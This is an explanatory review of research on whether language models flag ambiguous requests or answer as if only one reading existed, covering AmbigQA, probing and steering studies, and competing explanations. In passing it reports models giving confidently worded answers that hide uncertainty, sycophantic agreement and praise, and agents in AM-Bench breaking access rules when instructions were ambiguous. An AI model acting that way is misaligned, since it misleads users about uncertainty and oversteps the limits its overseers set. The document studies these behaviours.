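# Whether language models flag ambiguity or smooth it over, and whether that tendency can be trained

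## What it means to flag ambiguity or smooth it over

People often write requests to large language models that have more than one reasonable reading. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?" Film versions of the musical *Annie* came out in 1982, 1999 and 2014, each with a different girl in the title role, and the question doesn't specify which film the user means. A model flags the ambiguity if it tells the user that the question could refer to more than one film, and smooths it over if it answers as if there were only one.

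Most of what a model can do with such a question falls under five kinds of reply.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Silent choice | "Aileen Quinn." |
| Answer with its assumption stated | "Assuming you mean the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn." |
| List of answers by reading | "Aileen Quinn in 1982, Alicia Morton in 1999, Quvenzhané Wallis in 2014." |
| Clarifying question | "Which film do you mean: 1982, 1999 or 2014?" |
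| Abstention | "I can't answer that." |

Only the silent choice smooths the ambiguity over completely. The stated assumption, the list and the clarifying question all flag it. An assumption adds half a sentence to the response, a list gets longer with each interpretation, and a question delays the answer by a whole turn. Abstention counts as flagging only if the model gives its reason, because a bare refusal doesn't tell the user that three films are the problem.

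Real replies mix these forms. In *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which a model answers from a set of documents, the target reply describes each option if there are two or three and only names them if there are four to eight. It always ends by asking the user for more information. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) compares instructions to ask about every unstated factor, to ask about at most three, and to give a plausible answer for each factor without asking.

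Many experiments sort replies more coarsely than this. Su and Cardie had a judge model classify each reply as a refusal, a clarifying question or an answer, so the bare "Aileen Quinn" and the full list of three actresses both count as answers. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, put models in conversation with a simulated user and counted an incorrect assumption whenever a model proceeded on the wrong reading, even if it stated the assumption first. A low rate of clarifying questions is therefore weaker evidence of smoothing over than it seems, because a model can also flag ambiguity while answering.

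Hedges cause a similar confusion. A hedge is wording that lowers the stated confidence of a claim, and "probably Aileen Quinn" is a hedge that gives no hint of the other two films. Hedges can be vague even about confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Some benchmarks use the term "hedging" more broadly. *It Depends* (2025) counts "if you meant X..." as hedging, and *MTRAG-UN* counts its lists of options, so a "hedging rate" in one paper may be close to a flagging rate in another.

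### Three sources of uncertainty

A model can have no grounds for giving a single answer because the request is underspecified, its sources disagree, or it lacks the relevant knowledge. The first two are forms of ambiguity and are the subject here. Lack of knowledge is a different problem, although research on ambiguity often includes it.

The Annie question leaves the user's meaning open. A request can also be clear but omit something the answer depends on, as when a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child and does not mention the child's weight. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls the first kind of request "ambiguous" and reserves "underspecified" for the second, and *LHAW* (2026) makes much the same distinction for long tasks that a model carries out on its own. Both count as ambiguity here, because in both the request supports several answers and the information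 given doesn't settle which is right. The distinction still matters for detection, because competing readings are present in the wording of a request, while nothing in the wording shows that a weight is missing. A model can fill in a typical value without any sign that it has done so.

Gaps of this sort are common in practice. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, a model that searches the literature and writes a report with citations. In 176 of the 203 cases where a researcher reworded a query after seeing the answer, the final wording contained information that the first had lacked. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked technical terms and 33% lacked preferences about the answer, with some lacking more than one. The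 sample is small, and looking only at reworded queries inflates the share, but real users left these gaps and later filled them themselves.

Sources may disagree even when the request is entirely clear. Suppose a user asks how many people died in a certain earthquake, and of two reports that look equally reliable, one gives 210 and the other 340. A clarifying question is little use here, because the user presumably does not know either. A more helpful reply gives both figures and the source of each. Such conflicts get less attention than unclear requests. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) treats conflicting evidence as its own category, alongside ambiguity, incompleteness and a general remainder. As a first check of whether a model represents these categories internally, the team wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one kind of uncertainty without naming it, took the difference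 between the model's internal states, and translated that difference into words. Ambiguous prompts yielded "ambiguous", conflicting evidence yielded "controversial" and "contentious", and incompleteness yielded "cannot" and "unable". The paper describes the probe as preliminary, but it suggests that models represent these situations differently.

Ignorance is different from ambiguity. The question "Who played Annie in the 1999 television film?" has one reading and one answer, and a model that doesn't know the answer should look it up or say so. Flagging the question as ambiguous would be a mistake, and one that models apparently tend to make. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models readily call a query ambiguous but seldom admit that they lack the ability to answer it.

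Researchers confuse ignorance with ambiguity partly because the usual tools reduce all uncertainty to one confidence score. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests how this affects the scores, using 539 matched sets of questions. Each set has a version with a single answer, a version with several acceptable answers (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War") and a version with so much context removed that no reading is better than another. The paper applies 16 ways of estimating confidence to five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. When several answers were acceptable, the scores showed too much uncertainty, because the models spread their probability over those answers. When context was missing, the scores showed too little uncertainty, less even than for plain factual errors, because the models nearly always settled on one reading and answered consistently.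 A method that detects ambiguity by looking for inconsistent answers will therefore miss the cases where a model has smoothed the ambiguity over.

A more direct way to tell the sources of uncertainty apart is to clarify the question and see what changes. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) samples ten answers to a question, rewrites the question to remove the ambiguity, and samples again. Uncertainty falls most for questions labelled ambiguous and least for those labelled as gaps in knowledge. It still falls a little for the latter, since a clearer question also helps a model retrieve what it has learned, so the test separates the causes imperfectly.

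### A disposition rather than an ability

Suppose a model names all three films when asked to list the possible readings of "Who played Annie?", but replies "Aileen Quinn" when asked only the question itself. The model is able to find the ambiguity but lacks the disposition to mention it, where a disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way that is stable across situations. Psychologists who study AI systems make the same distinction using the words "capability" and "propensity". In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do.

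A few years ago it was reasonable to think that language models lacked the ability to recognise ambiguity. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave models ambiguous sentences from a set of 1,645 examples annotated by linguists, and asked for rewrites that spelled out each meaning. Crowdworkers accepted only 32% of GPT-4's rewrites, compared with 90% of those in the dataset. More recent results suggest that models instead lack the disposition to flag ambiguity. Su and Cardie found that models often recognise an ambiguity when asked about it but rarely raise it in their answers.

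Dutta and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, tended to answer at once when given no instruction about ambiguity, as did Claude Opus 4.6. On one set of ambiguous questions, GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 incorrect assumptions per conversation. When it was told to ask for clarification wherever it detected ambiguity, that figure fell to 0.28. The model was the same in both conditions, so it must already have had much of the necessary ability. But the instruction also led it to ask unnecessary questions. Conversations grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2, and an average of 1.83 times per conversation, GPT-5.4 asked something that it had already asked or that the user had already settled.

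That overshoot is typical of dispositions, which can be too strong as well as too weak, whereas more ability never hurts. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option pays best on average, at $15. A timid chooser takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, which is worth $5 on average, but neither mistake comes from bad arithmetic. The paper therefore models success on a task as most likely when a tendency lies within a certain band and less likely on either side. A model that never flags ambiguity will fail the user who wanted the 2014 film, while one that always flags it will pester the user who named the film in the question.

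It is still unclear whether flagging is one stable disposition. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models towards or away from four tendencies, and found that measurements on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. One of the four was "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of making claims about things one does not know. This concerns ignorance more than ambiguity, but it is the closest to flagging of the 28 propensities in the battery of Romero and colleagues. Neither study applied the method to flagging itself.

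### AmbigQA, the standard set of ambiguous questions

Much of the research uses questions from AmbigQA, which Sewon Min and colleagues released in 2020. They had annotators look for every plausible answer to questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. When a question had several answers, the annotators rewrote it once for each answer. The Annie question would become three, each naming a film. The dataset covers 14,042 questions, and more than half of the questions in Natural Questions were found to be ambiguous.

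AmbigQA is useful because it pairs vague questions with precise rewrites. A model that answers the rewrites correctly has the facts, so any trouble with the original question must come from something else. The 575 ambiguous questions that Su and Cardie sampled had 2,460 rewrites, or about 4.3 each. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) built on the same material in *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA*. They objected to answering every reading at once and attached a clarifying question to each of 5,653 ambiguous questions.

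Min and colleagues found many sources of ambiguity, including unclear references to events and to people or things. Su and Cardie sort the questions into six main types:

- time ("Who was the president?")
- identity, where different people or things share a name
- version, as with the three films of *Annie*
- scope ("Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could call for a continent or a single battle)
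- meaning, where the wording itself has two senses
- place, as when a programme starts on different dates in different countries

*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) instead groups questions by what their wording leaves undetermined: a missing component, a reference, or the perspective and level of detail.

The labels should be treated with some caution. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* calls them "rather subjective", and one of Su and Cardie's own examples shows why. "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" is ambiguous between the American and British broadcasts, but an American viewer wouldn't expect it to be. A model that answers such a question directly may be smoothing over the ambiguity or making the same guess a sensible person would.

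### How developers train a model

Training has several stages, and each can strengthen or weaken the tendency to flag.

In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the word that actually follows more probable. The model gets most of its factual knowledge this way, including the names of the three actresses. At this stage it continues text and does not reliably answer requests, so it might follow the Annie question with two more quiz questions.

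Supervised fine-tuning turns the model into an assistant. The developer collects requests paired with good replies, written by people or other models, and trains the model to imitate the replies. The model learns to answer vague questions with a single name if the example replies do that, or to ask clarifying questions if the examples include them.

Comparing two replies is easier than writing a perfect one, so developers also collect ratings. A rater might see the bare "Aileen Quinn" next to the list of three actresses and mark the better reply. The developer uses many such judgments to train a reward model, a separate model that scores a reply to a request. The score is meant to predict what raters would prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to many requests, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more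 likely. For some tasks an automatic check replaces the reward model, for instance by comparing the reply with a stored answer, so a clarifying question gets no reward if the stored answer is "Aileen Quinn".

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. The developer takes pairs of preferred and rejected replies and trains the model directly to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. To teach a model to flag ambiguity, a developer could use the list of actresses as the preferred reply and the bare name as the rejected one.

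Su and Cardie blame preference training, meaning training on ratings by reinforcement learning or DPO, for models' tendency to smooth over ambiguity. They argue that raters reward replies that seem helpful, and that models learn to leave ambiguity out when mentioning it is not rewarded. This is still a conjecture, because their experiments compared finished models and did not vary the training.

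## Four views of why models smooth over ambiguity

Researchers hold four main views on why models smooth over ambiguity. Some, like Su and Cardie, attribute it to training that rewards confident answers. Some think that models mostly fail to notice the ambiguity. Others argue that answering straight away is often right, and others doubt that there is a single tendency to explain. Few papers support only one of these views.

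### A habit learned from reward

On the reward view, models detect much of the ambiguity they don't mention, and they learn not to mention it because people rate a confident, complete answer above one that raises a doubt. Su and Cardie think the same reasoning applies to any behaviour where a model doesn't earn the most reward by being truthful about the information it has.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why raters would prefer the less helpful reply. People in conversation build common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share, by asking what the other person meant and checking that they have understood. When GPT-3.5 took over the expert's turns in conversations about teaching, emotional support and persuasion, its replies were on average 77.5% less likely than the human expert's to include such questions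 or checks. The paper attributes this partly to rating replies one at a time. A clarifying question helps only on the next turn, so a rater who never sees that turn is comparing an answer with a reply that doesn't answer. Raters could therefore judge accuracy and relevance sensibly and still teach a model not to ask. The paper also found that, in one set of preference data, questions were rarer in preferred replies than in rejected ones.

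In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) develops the reward view using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar keeps track of the truth to conceal it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true and speaks to make an impression. DeVilling argues that preference training produces bullshit in this sense without anyone intending it. Raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which depends on whether the evidence supports the answer, so training makes the model seem more reliable without pushing it to be truthful. DeVilling calls this "structural indifference", a term that describes the reward and not a motive inside the model.

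DeVilling argues that better calibration would not help. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so of 50 questions on which it is 70% confident, it gets 35 right. But if it words all 50 answers as "The answer is X", the user can't tell that it is unsure. DeVilling imagines a student asking what caused the Bronze Age collapse. A model might put 40% on invasions by the Sea Peoples, 30% on climate change and 20% on systems collapse, then reply that the Sea Peoples caused it. The model's probabilities reflect the disagreement among historians, but the student never hears about it. DeVilling wants developers to reward models for matching how confidently they express a claim to how well the evidence supports it, but concedes that nobody has a good way to measure that support.

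*The Polite Liar* is a conceptual paper with no experiments, and most of its cases involve ignorance rather than ambiguity, such as a model giving the time in Tokyo with no access to a clock. It also claims that truth plays no part in the reward, but the reward view doesn't depend on a claim that strong. Raters do care about accuracy when they can check it, and Shaikh and colleagues' argument holds even if they do.

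If the reward view is right, a model should be able to tell ambiguous requests from clear ones when asked. It should flag ambiguity less often as preference training proceeds, and changing the reward should quickly restore flagging without teaching the model anything new about ambiguity.

### A failure to detect ambiguity

According to the detection view, models often can't tell an ambiguous request from a clear one. If so, rewarding them for flagging ambiguity would just lead them to question more clear requests, so their detection has to improve first.

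The classic evidence is the 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, which introduced the AmbiEnt dataset. Each example pairs a sentence with a claim and asks whether the sentence makes the claim true, makes it false or leaves it open. One example pairs "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" with the claim that the cat was not hit. The claim is false if the speaker is breaking bad news, but remains open if the speaker is only worried. Liu and colleagues ran three tests on the ambiguous examples.

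In the first, which asked models to write out the readings, GPT-4 did best, with 32%. ChatGPT scored 18%, and none of the other four models exceeded 10%. The models then judged true-or-false statements about what a sentence may, cannot or can only mean. GPT-4 scored 63%, where guessing would give 50%. For 76% of pairs of readings, it contradicted itself by agreeing that the sentence could mean either one, but also that it could *only* mean the first and could *only* mean the second.

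The third test checked whether the probabilities a model assigns to possible next sentences allow for every reading. FLAN-T5 did best, passing on 81% of examples compared with 33% for chance, although crowdworkers had accepted none of its written readings. The test could not include ChatGPT or GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities. So a model may have some information about several readings without being able to write them out, which would count against the detection view.

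The 90% figure for people, against GPT-4's 32%, also needs care because it measures how often crowdworkers endorsed readings that linguists had written. An ordinary person might not have come up with those readings. When nine crowdworkers each had to give one answer to an ambiguous example, they hardly agreed. When they were shown the possible readings, on average 94% of them accepted every correct one. This suggests that people, too, can settle on one reading and recognise the others once someone points them out.

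Liu and colleagues doubted that larger models would clearly do better, because they might favor common readings over rare ones. Newer models do better on many tasks, but good evidence still supports the detection view, mainly from requests with missing information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and other models on problems that lacked a known number of facts. On logic problems with two facts missing, models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. They could solve the logic problems when they had all the facts, so the difficulty was in seeing what was missing. A learned reluctance to question users can hardly explain this, because estimating the number of missing facts doesn't require asking a user anything.

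*RPCBench* (2026), which tests models that recommend products and other items, reports a similar weakness. Models caught only 10% of underspecified requests, compared with 77% of requests for something outside the available data. They mostly treated a missing constraint as an ordinary part of what the user wanted. But the benchmark tests whether models raise problems unprompted, so they may have noticed some of the other 90% without mentioning them.

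Even Su and Cardie's results offer the detection view some support, because neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4 separated ambiguous questions from clear ones well when asked to judge them directly. GPT-4o labelled 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. GPT-4 identified only 15% of the ambiguous questions.

The detection view is weaker where it expects general progress to solve the problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks. One version of each task was safe to carry out, and the other had a single change, such as a missing parameter or an ambiguous action, that should have made the model refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and success on the benchmark was largely independent of general task-solving ability. A defender can reply that noticing gaps is a separate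 ability that needs its own training, but that gives up the claim that better reasoning and knowledge will be enough.

The detection view predicts that pushing a model to flag more will make it flag clear requests almost as often as ambiguous ones. Shaikh and colleagues saw something like this when they told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions in emotional-support conversations. It asked follow-up questions in 42% of its replies, up from 11% and well above the human rate of 28%, but it became only slightly better at asking where the human supporters had asked.

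### Answering first is often right

People who hold the answer-first view doubt that failing to flag ambiguity is always a fault. Speakers leave things out on purpose to save time, and they expect the listener to fill in the rest. If the listener guesses wrong, the speaker can usually correct it in a few words. A clarifying question always takes an extra turn, but a guess needs a correction only when it is wrong.

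*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) provides the best evidence that people behave this way. In the 100 conversations it covers, one player, the architect, could see a target structure in Minecraft and told another, the builder, how to build it. The builders often asked questions, but hardly ever about ambiguous references. Only one ambiguous reference was even close to the subject of a later clarifying question. Many of the ambiguities were harmless, such as "that's perfect", where nobody needs to know exactly what "that" covers. When a reference did matter, the builder typically placed a block and waited for a correction.

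The human builders saved their questions for the task itself, such as "both sides or just this one?" The language models asked more about references than the builders did, and less about the task. So the study suggests that models ask about the wrong things as well as too rarely. It also shows that guessing can create extra work. One builder, told to do "the same thing on the other side", went ahead without asking and had to revise the work extensively. At the same point, a model had asked which way to mirror the blocks.

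The answer-first view therefore needs a way to tell which ambiguities matter. *LHAW* identifies them by running agents on tasks with information removed. It calls a gap "outcome-critical" if the agents consistently fail without the missing information, and "divergent" or "benign" otherwise, depending on how the attempts end. On the answer-first view, a sensible model would ask about outcome-critical gaps and guess at benign ones. Shaikh and colleagues partly agree, accepting that assuming common ground may be fine in casual conversation but not in teaching or therapy.

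If this view justifies how models behave now, they should stay silent mainly where silence does little harm. But in *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents seldom asked about ambiguous rules even when they risked breaking an access rule, which is harder to undo than misplacing a block. The agents carried out computer tasks under rules about what they could access or change. With full instructions, 98.7% of runs kept to the rules. When the rules were ambiguous, agents still completed the task in 72% of runs, but only 47% of runs kept to the rules as intended.

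The argument also has a gap. The delay a question causes is a reason not to ask it, but can't justify leaving an assumption unstated, since stating one delays nobody. Silence could be justified when an ambiguity is so trivial that even half a sentence about it would be clutter.

### Separate habits rather than one trait

The first three views assume that models have a general tendency to smooth over ambiguity. The separate-habits view is that they have no such tendency. A model may ask questions in a chat, guess when it writes code and merge conflicting sources when it summarises, all for unrelated reasons.

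Psychologists have argued for decades about whether circumstances or character better explain people's behaviour. Situationists favour circumstances, citing experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) extends the debate to language models, noting that many tests of their moral judgement assume stable values.

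*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) is the sharpest critique of the idea that models have stable traits. Personality questionnaires mix items such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who tends to agree with any statement agrees with both. On a scale from 1 to 5, half the difference between the average answers to the two kinds of item measures the trait, and half their sum, minus the midpoint of 3, measures the bias toward agreeing. A model that answers 4 to everything has a trait score of zero and a bias of one point. This bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between the 56 models tested, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. It was smaller in more capable models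 but did not disappear.

Similarly, a model that flags every question as ambiguous will seem very good at detecting ambiguity in any test that contains only ambiguous questions.

Huang and colleagues measured how often five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, asked for clarification in four harnesses, the software that supplies an agent's context and manages its use of tools. The rate of requests varied more between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than between models (3.9 points). One harness, NullClaw, produced most of the spread, with requests in 26.6% of runs against 8.5–10.7% in the other three. The result shows that the tendency to ask can depend heavily on the harness as well as the model, but it doesn't show that this is usually the case.

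Studies of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter users, suggest that a single label can cover several habits. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise have separate internal representations, and that researchers could change one without changing the other. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy. A classifier that saw only the text identified the mode just 57.8% of the time, but the three modes were perfectly separable in the model's internal states from the fourteenth layer on. If flagging is similar, stating an assumption and reporting a conflict between sources could be unrelated inside a model, though neither paper tested this.

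Other researchers think a model's habits come from one underlying character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a model that is candid about an unclear question is expressing a candid character, and should be candid elsewhere too. Anthropic's *persona vectors*, patterns of activity in a model's network that control its character traits, fit this view because they let researchers locate a trait in the network and adjust it. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports coherent and fairly stable profiles, but it relies on the kind of psychological tests that Meyer and colleagues criticise, and it acknowledges that the profiles may reflect common patterns of language.

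*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) raises a possibility between the two. In people, a trait is an average tendency across many situations, so someone who is talkative on the whole can still be quiet at a funeral. Models that flag ambiguity in some settings and not in others might be adjusting to context in the same way. Distinguishing this from a set of separate habits would require changing the tendency in one setting and checking whether it also changes in the others.

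### Where the views agree and where they conflict

Two quantities help compare the views. Sensitivity is how well a model's flags separate ambiguous requests from clear ones, and the threshold is how strong the signs of ambiguity must be before the model flags a request. On the reward view, training has set the threshold too high. On the detection view, the problem is low sensitivity. On the answer-first view, a high threshold is acceptable when the stakes are low. On the separate-habits view, each task has its own threshold.

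A model can have both low sensitivity and a high threshold, and the first may even lead to the second. If early models raised doubts at random, raters had good reason to mark those replies down, and training then suppressed useful flags along with useless ones. The two views may also be right about different cases. Su and Cardie used questions with competing readings, while the newer evidence for the detection view comes mostly from requests that leave something out, and omissions are harder to spot.

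The reward and answer-first views can agree entirely about the cause, since both allow that raters dislike being asked. They disagree about whether the raters are wrong. The real conflicts are over which problem limits a given model on a given kind of request, and over whether there is one disposition or many. They come down to these factual questions:

1. Do models notice ambiguity that they do not mention? The reward view needs them to do so in most cases.
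2. Does preference training reduce flagging? If models flagged just as rarely before it, the reward view loses its main cause.
3. Can training increase flags on ambiguous requests without increasing them on clear ones? Quick success would suggest that the ability was already there.
4. Does flagging learned in one domain appear in others? A single character predicts that it will, and separate habits predict that it mostly won't.
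5. What happens when a model answers from retrieved documents? If detection is the problem, documents that set out several answers should make flagging more common. If the problem is a habit of answering, they may simply give the model more to answer with.
6. Does flagging improve along with factual accuracy once researchers measure the two separately? It should if better knowledge is what models lack.
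7. How often does a wrong guess cost the user more than a flag would have? The answer-first view depends on this being uncommon.

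## Whether models notice ambiguity that they do not mention

The reward view holds only if models notice most of the ambiguity they leave out of their answers. Researchers have tested this by asking models to judge questions, examining models' internal states as they process a question, and giving models a reason to exploit a second reading.

### Asking models to judge a question

Su and Cardie gave ten models the same 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. In one test the models answered the questions, and a judge model, GPT-5 nano, sorted their replies. In another they saw a definition of ambiguity and labelled each question ambiguous or unambiguous.

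| Model | Ambiguous questions labelled ambiguous | Clear questions labelled ambiguous | Clarifying questions in replies to ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
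| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% |

Eight of the ten models labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous questions correctly. But when they had to answer those questions, none asked for clarification more than 5% of the time, and seven gave an answer more than 95% of the time. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing".

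The evidence that models know when a question is ambiguous is weaker than the 60–80% figure suggests, because most models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ten, applied the label to ambiguous questions 24 percentage points more often than to clear ones. The difference was only 1.5 points for Qwen2.5 14B, which called about two thirds of all the questions ambiguous. The prompt probably encouraged this by defining ambiguity to include any question that could refer to different time periods or contexts, as a great many questions could. AmbigQA's labels are also debatable, so some of the apparent false alarms may be correct.

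Models that gave the right label often gave different reasons than people did. Su and Cardie had GPT-5 sort the models' explanations by type of ambiguity. Nearly all the models attributed the ambiguity to shared names more often than humans did, and to unclear scope much less often.

The models may also have flagged more ambiguity than the table suggests, because the clarification rate doesn't count replies that list several readings or state an assumption. GPT-5 nano, the judge, found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, a clarifying question in 0.3% and no refusals, yet it marked only 91.7% as containing an answer and nothing else. The unexplained 7% or so could be replies with some other kind of qualification, or mistakes by the judge.

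If the models had listed an answer for every reading, the list would often have contained errors, because even the best model answered every precise rewrite correctly for only 22% of the ambiguous questions. But a model can ask which reading the user means without knowing the answers, so gaps in knowledge can't explain why the models so rarely asked.

A more serious objection is that Su and Cardie told the models to answer directly, so the results show little about what the models would do by default. The appendix does include results from a run labelled "refuse_if_ambiguous", which the paper doesn't explain but which presumably told the models to refuse ambiguous questions. Refusing should have sharply lowered their accuracy on those questions, but the six GPT models' accuracy moved by four points at most, so they apparently kept answering.

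The models tested are also old. The newest GPT model is from April 2025. The text says the Claude models are version 3.5, but the appendix lists results for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, from autumn 2025. The closest evidence for 2026 models is Dutta and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.4 could catch more ambiguity than it normally mentioned, but they didn't repeat the labelling test.

### The effect of retrieved passages

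Su and Cardie repeated their tests with Wikipedia passages supplied alongside each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. They also made clarifying questions even rarer, and no model asked them more often than before. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%.

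Su and Cardie conclude that the passages did not help models recognise ambiguity, and acted mainly as a cue that the question had an answer. Their figures could also mean that the passages helped models tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. With passages, the models labelled far fewer clear questions as ambiguous, so the average gap between the shares of ambiguous and clear questions they labelled ambiguous grew from 12 percentage points to 21. The gap grew for nine of the ten models.

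But the passages had the opposite effect on the precise rewrites, and the average gap between each ambiguous question and its own rewrite shrank from 15 points to 7. Perhaps passages about three film versions of *Annie* make even "Who played Annie in the 1982 film?" look ambiguous. If so, the models were judging the variety in the passages more than the wording of the question. Either way, better separation of ambiguous from clear questions did not lead to more clarification.

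Even a perfect score on the labelling test would not show that a model notices ambiguity when it answers questions. Asking whether a question is ambiguous prompts the model to check for ambiguity, which it may not do when its task is only to answer. Testing whether it detects ambiguity during ordinary answering requires examining its internal states.

### Probes and steering

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. These models split a question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. Zhang and colleagues call each position in the list a "neuron".

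A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether those numbers contain information about some property, here ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues built theirs as follows:

1. They ran the model on a question and recorded the numbers at the 14th layer, before the model wrote any of its reply.
2. They averaged the numbers over all the tokens, which gave one list per question.
3. The probe multiplied each number in the list by a weight, added up the results and converted the total into a probability that the question was ambiguous.
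4. They fitted the weights on 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions, then tested the probe on 1,000 new questions of each kind.

The probes classified 91–95% of AmbigQA questions correctly, and 94–97% of questions from SituatedQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on time or place. When prompted to detect ambiguity, the same models reached at most 60% accuracy, not far above chance. The signal was concentrated enough that probes using one neuron in Mistral and Gemma, or three in Llama, still scored 89–97%.

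If these probes really detect ambiguity, the result strongly supports the reward view, because it means a model encodes nearly all ambiguity before it starts answering. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried activation steering, changing the model's internal numbers as it ran to see whether its behaviour changed.

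They collected 100 clear questions and 100 ambiguous ones on which the model had abstained, which included asking for clarification. They then calculated the direction in the model's internal numbers that best distinguished the two groups. Finally, they reran 500 ambiguous questions that the model had answered directly, adding a multiple of that direction to the internal numbers.

Changing only the one to three ambiguity neurons turned 12–52% of the direct answers into abstentions, with the highest rates in Llama. Changing all the neurons turned 54–93% of the direct answers into abstentions. Steering the ambiguity neurons in the opposite direction produced direct answers to 17–56% of the questions on which the models had abstained.

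### Whether the probes detect ambiguity or detail

Zhang and colleagues made their clear questions by adding detail to the ambiguous ones. For example, they clarified "Who was the president in 1989?" by adding "in Russia". The clear questions were therefore typically longer and more specific, so a probe that responded only to length or detail could have scored well without detecting ambiguity.

In Su and Cardie's results, Qwen2.5 14B applied the label "ambiguous" to 70% of the ambiguous questions, 49% of their rewrites, and 68% of the questions that were clear from the start. The model seems to have responded more to the detail added in the rewrites than to whether a question was clear, so the drop from 70% to 49% may not show that it can detect ambiguity.

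The usual remedy is to compare the probe with a classifier given only surface features of the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a probe is evidence of internal information only to the extent that it outperforms a classifier given features such as length and keywords, and adds that most probing studies omit this comparison. *Excess Separability* (2026) likewise calls for a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between two sets of questions. Zhang and colleagues compared their probes with prompting and with a measure of the model's uncertainty, but neither comparison rules out that the probes rely on length.

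There is a specific reason to suspect length in Mistral 7B. Zhang and colleagues' single ambiguity neuron in that model is number 2070, the same position where *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found enormous, nearly constant numbers. The paper found that models have a few such numbers at fixed positions in their lists, on the first token and a handful of others.

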